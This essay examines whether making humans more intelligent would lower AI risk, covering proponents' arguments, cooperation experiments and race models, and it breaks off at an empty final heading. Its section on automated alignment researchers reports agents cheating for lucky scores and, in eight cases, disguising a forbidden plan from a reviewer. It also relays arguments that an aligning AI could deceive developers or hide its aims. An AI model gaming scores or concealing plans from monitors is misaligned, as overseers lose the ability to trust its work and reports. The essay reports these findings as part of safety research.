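# Human intelligence augmentation as a hedge against AI risk

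## What human intelligence augmentation is, and why it is proposed as a hedge

Human intelligence augmentation is any means of making people better at solving problems that require thinking. It includes keeping lead away from small children so that their brains develop normally, teaching adults to judge probabilities, choosing among embryos, giving people drugs or brain implants, and writing software that does some of people's thinking for them. Some writers call it "amplification" or "enhancement" instead. Most of these projects began for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence, but a small group of researchers and donors now supports them for another reason. They think that more capable people would lower the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and that some of the money meant to reduce that chance should fund augmentation.

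### The terms

These donors are worried about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They mostly expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI, which is partly why their forecasts of its arrival differ. Some mean a further stage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

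*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do this reliably. Capabilities research makes them more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Much of the trouble with the argument for augmentation as a hedge arises because the same gifted person can do either kind of research.

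Nearly every claim about augmentation is stated in IQ points. An IQ test is a set of short problems in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Test makers scale the scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On a bell curve, about two people in three then score between 85 and 115, about 1 in 44 score above 130, and about 1 in 740 score above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. Scores correlate fairly strongly with school grades and more weakly with job performance and income. They reflect little of a person's honesty or persistence, and no standard test measures how well someone can work for years on an unsolved problem.

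Alignment may well be a question of that kind. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who campaigns for augmentation, concedes part of the point in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, where he calls IQ "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability". He gives no evidence that it is sufficient, and the qualities he wants to increase include wisdom, taste and judgement, which IQ tests barely measure.

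Augmentation can also be strong or weak. Strong augmentation is a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points or more, enough to take an average person to exceptional ability. Benson-Tilsen aims higher still, for many people to be seven standard deviations above the mean. That would be an IQ of 205, a level so rare, at roughly one person in a trillion, that testers could never find enough people to calibrate the scale. Weak augmentation gives small gains to many people. It does little to raise the maximum, but it puts more people near it. If everyone in a population gained 3 points, the share above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 390, provided the bell curve holds that far out. Which kind matters for AI depends on whether alignment needs more very able people or people abler than anyone now alive. Benson-Tilsen firmly believes it needs the latter. He thinks that getting rid of lead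 poisoning should be a priority, but that it would not greatly raise humanity's maximum.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates most of the worry about AI. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) claimed that the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than its population and output, and that computers, better notation, better methods and training could help people cope. He doubted that intelligence itself was what limited people. Benson-Tilsen, who belongs to the same tradition, takes the opposite view.

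Three years later, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

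In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI, because people have already passed the hardest stages of development. He had also hoped to find it clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

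Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he recalled that he had considered both AI and human intelligence augmentation at the start of his career, and had chosen AI mainly because he did not expect useful augmentation to arrive in time to matter.

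Bostrom was more favourable to augmentation. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief limit on the development of civilisation. In his 2014 book of the same title, he said smarter people would help with the "control problem", the problem of keeping a machine far more intelligent than its makers from acting against them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book, gives the reason in a discussion of simulated human brains: control is probably easier when the cognitive gap between the controllers and the AI is smaller.

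### Who proposes it now

Yudkowsky has since come to support augmentation, as the title of one interview, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, shows. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain their position in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call augmentation the most promising of several things to invest in after a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, because smarter humans could solve alignment while keeping ordinary human motives. They state plainly that it cannot replace the halt or run alongside an AI race. So the 2008 objection still holds in their view, and the halt is meant to answer it.

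Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI. According to a hostile profile in Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that no one alive was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates reprogenetics, technology that lets parents choose or change the genes of their future children. *New cause area* (2026), his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case for it to donors. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to give where the money does the most good. In the comments, he explained that he avoids the word "enhancement" because it presumes a settled notion of what makes a person better, which he regards as the core of eugenics. Some readers thought the subject was eugenics whatever it was called and wanted it off the forum.

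He also blogs as tsvibt, and his fullest statement on AI is there. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) gives his reasons for thinking that augmentation lowers existential risk, one of which is that Yudkowsky thinks so. A donor should therefore not treat these proponents' views as fully independent.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises on the giving of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million to distribute. Its organisers give a different reason for enhancement from Yudkowsky and Soares. They fear that AI could replace the human species, and they see enhancement, especially of intelligence, as a way for people to keep pace with it economically and ecologically. This goal assumes that AI keeps advancing, and it would require gains across very many people, whereas a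 research effort during a halt in AI development could manage with far fewer.

### The argument in four premises

With the differences between its supporters set aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. More capable people would, on balance, lower the risk from AI.
2. The gain can come in time to affect what happens.
3. The money buys a real gain in what people can do.
4. The next dollar does more there than it would in alignment work.

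If all four premises hold, a donor who cares about AI risk should move some money from alignment work to augmentation, and should stop when the fourth is no longer true.

The first premise is open to doubt because smarter people can go into AI capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen wrote a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, on the ways augmentation might do harm. The second premise depends on timing. A commenter on *New cause area* pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, and that AGI might come first. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody should be very sure it will; he thinks it unreasonable, for instance, to put more than 80% probability on AGI arriving within 15 years. The third premise is the most ordinary of the four because trials and population studies can test it, and the results may differ between iodine and brain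 implants.

The fourth premise concerns what additional funding would achieve. Past results are a poor guide to this, because a field that has already funded its best projects may have only weaker ones left. Yudkowsky raised another objection in 2008, arguing that unless a technique produces a mind smarter than any existing human, the same time and effort might do more good if spent finding an extremely smart living person and setting them to work on the problem. This is a strong objection to expensive techniques with modest gains, but it has less force against cheap gains for millions of people, some of whom would otherwise never have become researchers.

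If the second or third premise is false, the money doesn't reduce AI risk, though the children it reached may still be healthier or better taught. If the first premise is false, the money increases that risk, and the better the programme works, the larger the increase.

### Hedge, complement or diversification

Supporters often present augmentation as a hedge. The commenter who raised the problem of dates ended by recommending some funding "for the sake of portfolio diversification, a sort of hedge investment". Diversification and hedging are different, and donors could easily confuse both with a third idea.

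Suppose a family lives by selling tomatoes, which need a hot summer. Fertiliser for the tomatoes is a complement, because it makes the main crop more productive and is worth nothing in a year when that crop fails. Cabbages are a hedge, because they do best in the cool, wet summers that ruin tomatoes, so they pay off mainly when the tomatoes do not. Keeping hens is only diversification, because hens lay in any weather. They steady the family's income but don't lay especially well in a bad year for tomatoes.

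Whether augmentation works as a hedge against the failure of alignment work depends on why that work fails. If the problem is too hard for today's researchers, but AI development has slowed or stopped and there are decades to spare, augmentation would help. If AGI instead arrives in ten years, before the researchers have finished, a child whose parents chose her genes this year would be nine or ten, too young to help. Augmentation that works through children is therefore no hedge against early AI, which is the case many alignment researchers fear most.

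If abler people go into alignment work and do it better, augmentation complements that work, and the two budgets should grow together. Augmentation also complements a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation needs a halt first, and Benson-Tilsen says that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out". If both claims are right, a donor who thinks a halt is impossible has little reason to fund the slow kinds of augmentation, at least as protection against AI.

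### Five kinds of investment

The lag in the table below is the time between spending money and the first effect on AI risk, including the years children take to grow up. The figures are rough and are based mainly on how long people take to grow up and train.

| Investment | What it includes | Usual lag |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood health | Less lead, more iodine, better nutrition | 20 to 30 years |
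| Schooling and talent | Better teaching, training in judgement, finding gifted people | Months for adults; 5 to 20 years for children |
| Genes of embryos | Choosing among embryos, editing their genes | 20 to 25 years from birth, plus any years of research first |
| Enhancing adults | Drugs, brain training, implants, gene editing | Weeks or months once a method works; unknown for methods still in research |
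| Software for thinking | Tools that help people reason, search and check | Months to a few years |

The keenest proponents mostly rate the quick options lowest. Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain training, drugs supposed to sharpen thinking, and software aids as "weaksauce", and calls engineering the genes of future children "the way that will work". Engelbart, by contrast, advised in 1962 that people pursue the quickest gains first and use the added ability to reach the next ones.

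## How more capable people could lower the risk from AI

More capable people might lower the risk from AI in four ways. Smarter researchers might solve alignment. A more intelligent population might make better decisions together. People might grow prosperous enough by their own efforts to have less reason to build AGI. Those now building AGI might see the danger and stop. Each proposal would require enhancing different people in different numbers, and evidence for one often does not apply to the others.

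### Smarter researchers solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment has a solution but that nobody alive is close to it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they add that current researchers' belief that they have a solution is only weakly related to whether they have one. They compare the field to alchemy. An alchemist who felt sure he could turn lead into gold knew far less than a nuclear physicist who can do it, but he could not feel the difference. In most sciences, experiments expose such mistakes in time to correct them, but a mistake about a superintelligent machine might kill everyone first.

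They propose augmenting people to one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They hope such people would notice when they were rationalising and would stop expecting clever but wrong ideas to work. Einstein is their model because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They also describe humans as "pre-aligned" because the most gifted people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds friendly may have quite different ones. The augmented researchers would need only enough ability to design a safe machine, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

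This argument assumes that people's confidence tracks the truth more closely as their intelligence rises. Einstein's career gives some reason to doubt this, since he spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. A defender can answer that people more intelligent than Einstein would do better, but nobody can test this until such people exist.

The argument also assumes that some gain in intelligence would be large enough to solve the problem but small enough to leave human motives unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares call the enhancement they want modest, though it would take people beyond Einstein, and Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is not modest. Some critics reply that anyone who fears a machine far smarter than people should also fear a person that much smarter who still wants status as other people do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it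 is reasonable to worry about a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. These precautions suit adults better than embryos, because nobody can observe altruism in an embryo.

Benson-Tilsen argues on the tsvibt blog that extra brainpower should help safety research more than capabilities research. People who want only to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but people who want a safe AGI must succeed at the first attempt. Solving a problem in one attempt depends more on theory and foresight than on trial and error, so better thinking helps most there. The argument is good if extra ability goes equally to both kinds of work, but capabilities research may well attract more of it.

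### AI systems as rival researchers

If there are too few people who can do alignment research, AI may fill the gap sooner than biological enhancement can. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong AI model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised so that the model complies). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to behave better. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on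 one processor and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests. On each test, they measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed, so an improvement from 60% to 90% closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability, and they hid one more test from the agents. On that hidden test, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

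Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety took up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. A full run by five agents cost at most $960 (5 agents × 48 hours × $4), excluding the cost of processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

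The test favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that the best researchers at leading companies might have done better. Their result still weakens the case for paying for more alignment researchers of ordinary ability, at least for this kind of work.

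In a trial closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, monitoring in the study caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these were repeat runs in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

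Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this kind of evidence in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of their online supplement. They argue that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If developers kept asking an AI for new proposals until they found no flaw in one, that proposal might just be too complicated for them to follow. In their view, an AI able to solve the problem would also be able to deceive the developers. The August study mostly does not answer this objection, because researchers had already defined every fault it involved and knew how to measure it. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

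*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), raises a similar worry without assuming that any AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers most need to know whether a new system would behave badly when it had the power to do serious harm, but nobody can safely test this. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong. An AI trained on human approval would learn to make the mistakes that people approve of, and some of its other mistakes might be so unlike human ones that reviewers would not think to look for them.

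They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Their example is ten papers that each offer some evidence that a new system has no hidden aims. If the odds start even and each paper doubles the odds that the system has no hidden aims, ten independent papers raise them to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of hidden aims. If all ten papers depend on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of hidden aims is 33%. Agents that share training data are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more than ten papers.

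Automation may also help with the checking. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests using automated researchers to test and improve how people evaluate AI-made research. Bowkis and colleagues also want work on evaluation methods, but say that existing ones cannot yet combine correlated evidence properly. Other researchers doubt that alignment is still so hard. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, augmented researchers have much less to do.

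If he is wrong, someone still has to judge the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues consider selecting and training better human judges, but expect this to fall short because human judgement is limited, a limit Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise. AI agents therefore weaken the case for producing more researchers like today's, but not the case for producing a few people with much better judgement. This aim is narrower than raising IQ, and nobody has shown how to achieve it.

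### Better collective decisions

Even a complete solution to alignment would help only if companies and governments used it, and they may need to agree to slow AI development while researchers look for one. Each might want everyone to be careful but still gain by being the first to break the agreement. The hope is that more intelligent people would keep such agreements more often.

Economists have tested a small version of this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, a player earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same pair plays repeatedly, a player can earn more overall by cooperating, because a partner can punish defection in later rounds. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019)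 put people into groups of higher or lower intelligence and found that intelligence had a large and lasting effect on cooperation. The effect was strong in games where a choice that brought a gain now would lead to a loss later. The effects of agreeableness and conscientiousness faded.

The three economists then studied mixed groups in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). At the University of Heidelberg, 214 people took a 36-question reasoning test and came back on another day to play up to 42 repeated games, each with a new anonymous partner. Some sessions contained only higher scorers or only lower scorers, and others mixed them. Intelligence did not predict how people played at the start. Over the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more often than players in the mixed sessions, and players in the low-scoring sessions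 about 22% less often. The gap between the high-scoring and mixed sessions then disappeared, but the low-scoring sessions continued to cooperate less. Lower scorers made more errors in carrying out their strategies, and they learned to cooperate from higher-scoring partners. Higher scorers in mixed groups became less forgiving and earned a little less than they did among themselves, but average earnings across all players were higher with mixing.

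This is good evidence about students in a laboratory, but the rules of the game made cooperation easy to sustain. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), a working paper for the 2019 study, gives the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 48 units each per round, and two defectors earn 25 each. Someone who defects against a cooperator earns 50, so the immediate gain from defecting is only 2 units. In the Heidelberg experiment, each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, so a player could expect three more rounds on average. If the partner responded by defecting for good, the defector would lose 23 units in each of those rounds, or 69 in all. With these payoffs, cooperation between players who respond this way is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 8%.

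A race to build AGI may have very different payoffs from those in the experiments. A government that expects the first AGI to give it a decisive lead sees a large prize for defecting and perhaps no later round in which its rivals could punish it. Intelligence alone would not make it cooperate, and a clever government might defect sooner. Supporters can reply that there is no prize if AGI would kill the winner too. Cooperation would then depend on whether decision-makers understand the danger, which the experiments did not test.

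Another difficulty is that people would often know who had been augmented, whereas participants in the Heidelberg experiment did not know one another's scores. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more able players had less trust in less able partners. In a related coordination game, the more able players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

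Both findings support spreading gains widely. So does Benson-Tilsen, who argues on the tsvibt blog that a technology that empowers only a few people may let them escape society's control, while one that empowers everyone makes the majority better at restraining a reckless minority. But gains spread widely are likely to be small. In Heidelberg, the two groups differed by much more than the few points that weak augmentation offers, with IQs from 76 to 106 in the lower group and from 102 to 127 in the upper group.

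### Prosperity without AGI

Companies often justify AGI by saying it would bring cures for diseases, longer lives, and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen's third proposal is that people could produce these things themselves. If millions of exceptionally able people were already curing cancer, he argues, fewer people would want to risk building a machine that might kill everyone, and those who did would find it harder to defend their work in public.

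This assumes that people build AGI mainly because they want the things on that list. Some build it for profit, because the problem interests them, or because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. A company may also prefer a machine to an equally able person because it could copy the machine cheaply and run it all night. A richer society would still contain people with these motives, and it would have more money to spend on data centres.

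Benson-Tilsen's point about public justification is stronger. Opponents of an AGI ban can now argue that it would cause deaths by delaying medical research. That argument would be weaker if human researchers were visibly making rapid progress against disease, whatever the companies privately wanted. Such progress would help a campaign for a ban more than it would change minds in the industry. Weakening the argument this way would also require a great deal of prosperity, which could not come until the gifted children expected to create it had grown up.

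He also thinks that a more prosperous society would treat gifted children better, so fewer of them would turn to AI to escape bad schools and bullying. He suspects that some AI researchers began this way but admits that the share could be 4% or 40%, which makes the guess weak evidence. His broader evidence is that life has improved over several centuries, perhaps because people became richer and healthier and had less war. But people also developed nuclear weapons and began AI research during those centuries, so the trend does not show that wealth makes people more careful with dangerous technology.

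### Researchers who see the danger

Most people who lead AI capabilities research do not want to die. Benson-Tilsen infers that if they were intelligent enough to see that AGI would kill them, they would not want to build it. He compares this to the start of a pandemic, when someone with an intuitive grasp of exponential growth can be frightened by the first thousand cases while others see only a small number. He thinks more capable researchers would find the danger of AGI similarly concrete. Those who didn't might still lose confidence if many people who were clearly more capable and better informed kept telling them to stop.

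This argument assumes that the danger is as great as Benson-Tilsen believes. If it is not, more capable researchers would recognize that and continue their work. He also concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when their careers depend on it, though he expects this to get harder as a threat becomes more vivid. A researcher who fully understood the danger might also continue, believing that someone less careful would otherwise build powerful AI first.

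A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* wrote that about 11 million people already have IQs above 145, and that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not working to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago, the reader wrote, one could suppose that they had never thought about the subject. The reader now concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for "strategic competence", and that augmentation might create harder problems without improving people's ability to choose which problems to work on.

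The figure comes from applying the 1 in 740 rule to a world population of about 8.2 billion. Another commenter pointed out that test makers set the average at 100 using rich, healthy countries. If the world average is 90, an IQ of 145 is 3.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the number falls to about 1 million. A chatbot estimated 7.5 million from country data, but later checks lowered that somewhat, and the underlying data are poor. The objection hardly depends on the number, because a million people would be plenty if many of them worked on the problem.

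Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking the question through. He expected to keep valuing augmentation highly, but also to put more value on influencing other traits, on good parenting and on a better intellectual environment for augmented children. This is a large concession, because it means that higher intelligence would not reliably be enough by itself.

He could better defend his view by distinguishing AI researchers from the general public. Most people with high IQs work in other fields and have never studied AI risk closely, so their inaction is weak evidence of what abler specialists would conclude. But specialists disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea. Three researchers are too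 few to show how ability affects views on average, but a difference in raw ability is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers a short, general argument that avoids these details. It adapts the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of things merely because it is current.

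Suppose a critic claims that raising people's general ability would increase the existential risk from AI. Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask whether lowering ability by the same amount would also increase the risk. A critic who says yes believes that present human ability is at or near the safest level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because human ability did not evolve in response to AI. Bostrom and Ord argue that the critic then owes an explanation, and that without one we have reason to suspect bias.

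Bostrom and Ord's test only shifts the burden of argument, but Benson-Tilsen uses a version of it on the tsvibt blog to predict what augmentation would do. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it probably would. He admits that this is not really a proof.

A critic can answer the test by saying that less intelligence would lower the risk from AI. If the average IQ fell by 15 points, the share of people above today's 145 would fall from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 32,000, and AGI would probably take much longer to arrive. A critic who believes that risk rises with ability at every level has not assumed that the present level is special, so the test reveals no bias. Benson-Tilsen could reply that alignment research would slow down as well. But he would then have to show whether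 greater ability speeds up alignment research more than progress toward AGI, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

His conclusion can fail even if less intelligence would be worse, because a small increase in ability might raise the risk even if a large one would lower it. This could happen if a few extra IQ points gave the world more engineers who could build AGI, but solving alignment required people more capable than anyone alive.

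The critic can also give the explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests, for example, that laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in ability could weaken society's capacity to regulate dangerous technology. This is a better argument against rapid change than against higher ability itself.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a second test for objections of this sort. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a treatment can exactly offset the damage. Most people would want the treatment. Later the chemical disappears, leaving the treated population more intelligent than before. If nobody would want to undo the treatment, it is hard to say that the gain was bad. The example works well against a vague unease about enhancement, but it is less useful for judging AI risk, because people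 who refused to give up the gain would be thinking of their health, work and children, and might never have considered how it affected the chance of a catastrophe.

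## How more capable people could raise the risk from AI

More capable people would do almost every kind of research faster, including research on how to build AGI. An essay in Slate repeats Bostrom's calculation that if the world's 10 million scientists each became 1% more able, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined. The calculation applies equally to research on vaccines and research on nerve gas. A donor therefore needs to know about differential acceleration, or which kinds of work would speed up most with augmentation.

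According to the seminar outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Bostrom's rule is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. The rule does not settle what to do about augmentation, which he thinks could do both. It could prepare people to control a superintelligent machine, but it is also a possible route to superintelligence.

### A race between two projects

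Suppose that at the present pace researchers need 20 more years to build a dangerous AGI and 25 more years to learn how to align one. AGI then arrives five years too early. If augmentation multiplies the speed of capabilities research by *c* and the speed of alignment research by *a*, the times become 20/*c* and 25/*a* years. Alignment finishes first only if 25/*a* is less than 20/*c*, so *a* must be more than 1.25 times *c*.

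| Capabilities speed | Alignment speed | Years to AGI | Years to alignment | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 25 | AGI, by 5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | AGI, by 2.5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | A tie |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 8.3 | Alignment, by 1.7 years |

If AI capabilities research and alignment research both go twice as fast, AGI still arrives before alignment is solved, and the disaster comes ten years sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists this effect among the reasons to think augmentation is harmful. A supporter can reply that the gap between AGI and solving alignment has also halved, so a halt that began just before AGI became possible would have to last 2.5 years instead of five.

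The threshold also rises the longer augmentation takes to have an effect. If the extra ability appears after 10 years, capabilities research has 10 years of work left and alignment has 15, so alignment must speed up 15/10 = 1.5 times as much as capabilities research. If it appears after 15 years, the ratio is 10/5 = 2. After 20 years, capabilities research is already finished, so no speed-up is enough.

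### Why capabilities research may gain more

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that almost any general improvement in the world's ability to do research would favour unsafe AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI, his term then for aligned AI), he observed that a world with more geniuses would also have more of them working on unsafe AI. He thought many teams could build unsafe AI at once by combining pieces that work and using computing power to make up for weak theory, whereas he expected safe AI to need a long chain of insights, each building on the last.

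In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that capabilities researchers can learn by trial and error, combine a new training method with many existing designs, and borrow from chip design or neuroscience. Alignment researchers mostly cannot examine the problems that matter, because those appear only in an actual AGI. Much of their progress is learning why an approach must fail, and newcomers have to absorb those lessons before they can do anything useful. Benson-Tilsen also thinks alignment depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which a higher IQ may not bring.

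Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much the long chain of insights could matter. If a share *s* of a job must happen in sequence, doubling the number of equally good workers multiplies its speed by 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/2). If, for illustration, 20% of capabilities research and 60% of alignment research is sequential, twice as many researchers would make capabilities research 1.67 times as fast and alignment research 1.25 times as fast. AGI would then arrive after 12 years instead of 20, and alignment after 20 years instead of 25, so the gap would grow from five years to eight.

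But strong augmentation is supposed to produce better researchers as well as more of them, and better researchers can get through the sequential steps faster, though they can't speed up the building of chips and power stations. If capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting for computers, doubling their thinking speed makes their work only 1.33 times as fast overall. Alignment research that consists almost entirely of thinking would go about twice as fast. AGI would then take 15 years and alignment 12.5, so alignment would be finished first.

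Small, widespread gains in IQ mostly add able researchers, so they could raise the risk even if large gains lowered it. Benson-Tilsen accepts a version of this argument, in which capabilities research can use somewhat smart people, while alignment research benefits most from extremely smart people.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised other doubts. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential. Another put the argument's probability below 1% because it needed so many separate claims to be true. Someone replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. The comment about institutions is more useful because it suggests that donors could fund better ways to divide up alignment research.

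### Money, status and the size of each field

Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research applies enormous computing power to ideas that already work. At any given moment, it is more likely than Blue research to set off an intelligence explosion. Blue research looks for new ideas, often on ordinary computers, and does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

Augmentation would help Blue research more directly, because Blue researchers lack ideas more than they lack money. The work also appeals to people who like hard technical puzzles they can attempt alone. Blue research is also much harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and energy use, but they can't find a researcher working on a laptop in the same way. A halt on large training runs could therefore fail to stop the kind of research that augmentation speeds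 up most, and Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented researchers specifically for use during a halt.

AI capabilities research would gain less from better ideas than alignment research would, but it could attract more of the augmented people. It offers high salaries and prestige, and talented researchers have kept joining it even though warnings about AI were widely available. Augmented children would grow up to face the same warnings and incentives. The benefits of alignment research and campaigns for restraint would mostly be shared by everyone in the distant future, so they give individuals only a weak incentive to join.

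Still, alignment does not need most of the newcomers, because the field is small. Suppose 5,000 augmented researchers join a field with 50,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on alignment, and output rises in line with headcount. Alignment then needs only 366 of them, about 7%, to reach the 1.25 threshold, even if the other 4,634 all work on building AGI. Alignment grows to 1.366 times its former size and capabilities to 1.093 times, and 1.366/1.093 = 1.25. The headcounts are invented, and the assumption about output conflicts with the argument about sequential work. But the example shows why the claim that most clever people would join the AI companies is not enough to establish that augmentation would raise the risk.

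Benson-Tilsen replies differently on the tsvibt blog. He writes that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous research, that is already a central source of risk, and correcting it is so hard that it may require more brainpower. He doubts the sincerity of critics who believe society turns ability to bad ends but do not work on changing that. This charge is weak, since a person can think a problem is serious and have no idea how to solve it. His main point is fair, but augmented people would have to correct society's incentives before those incentives drew them into dangerous research too.

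### Why regulation may gain less

Governments could prevent the race from ending badly by restricting AGI research, but Benson-Tilsen suspects augmentation would do little to help them. Persuading legislators is mostly routine work. People need time to absorb a frightening idea, officials have other concerns, and nearly everyone involved in the next two decades has already been born, so they would receive little augmentation.

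Speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally can still raise the risk if protection depends on something that does not speed up, such as a treaty. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate, however clever the negotiators are. The treaty would come into force five years before AGI. If all AI research went twice as fast, AGI would arrive after 10 years, five years before the treaty.

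Benson-Tilsen adds that enforcement may fail suddenly, as it can with tax evasion and pirated media, once evaders get far enough ahead of enforcers. Augmentation might also start political fights that distract governments from AI. Countries that feared a rival's augmented citizens might hurry to build AGI before those citizens grew up. That rush could begin within a few years of the first announcement, while augmented children would take decades to help.

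Two points weigh against this pessimistic case. First, some regulatory work does lack ideas. Nobody yet knows how to keep the whole world from building AGI for a century, or how to verify that a rival has stopped. Second, faster methods, such as tools that help officials think or drugs for adults, would help current negotiators if they worked, so the pessimistic case is strongest against augmenting embryos.

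### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

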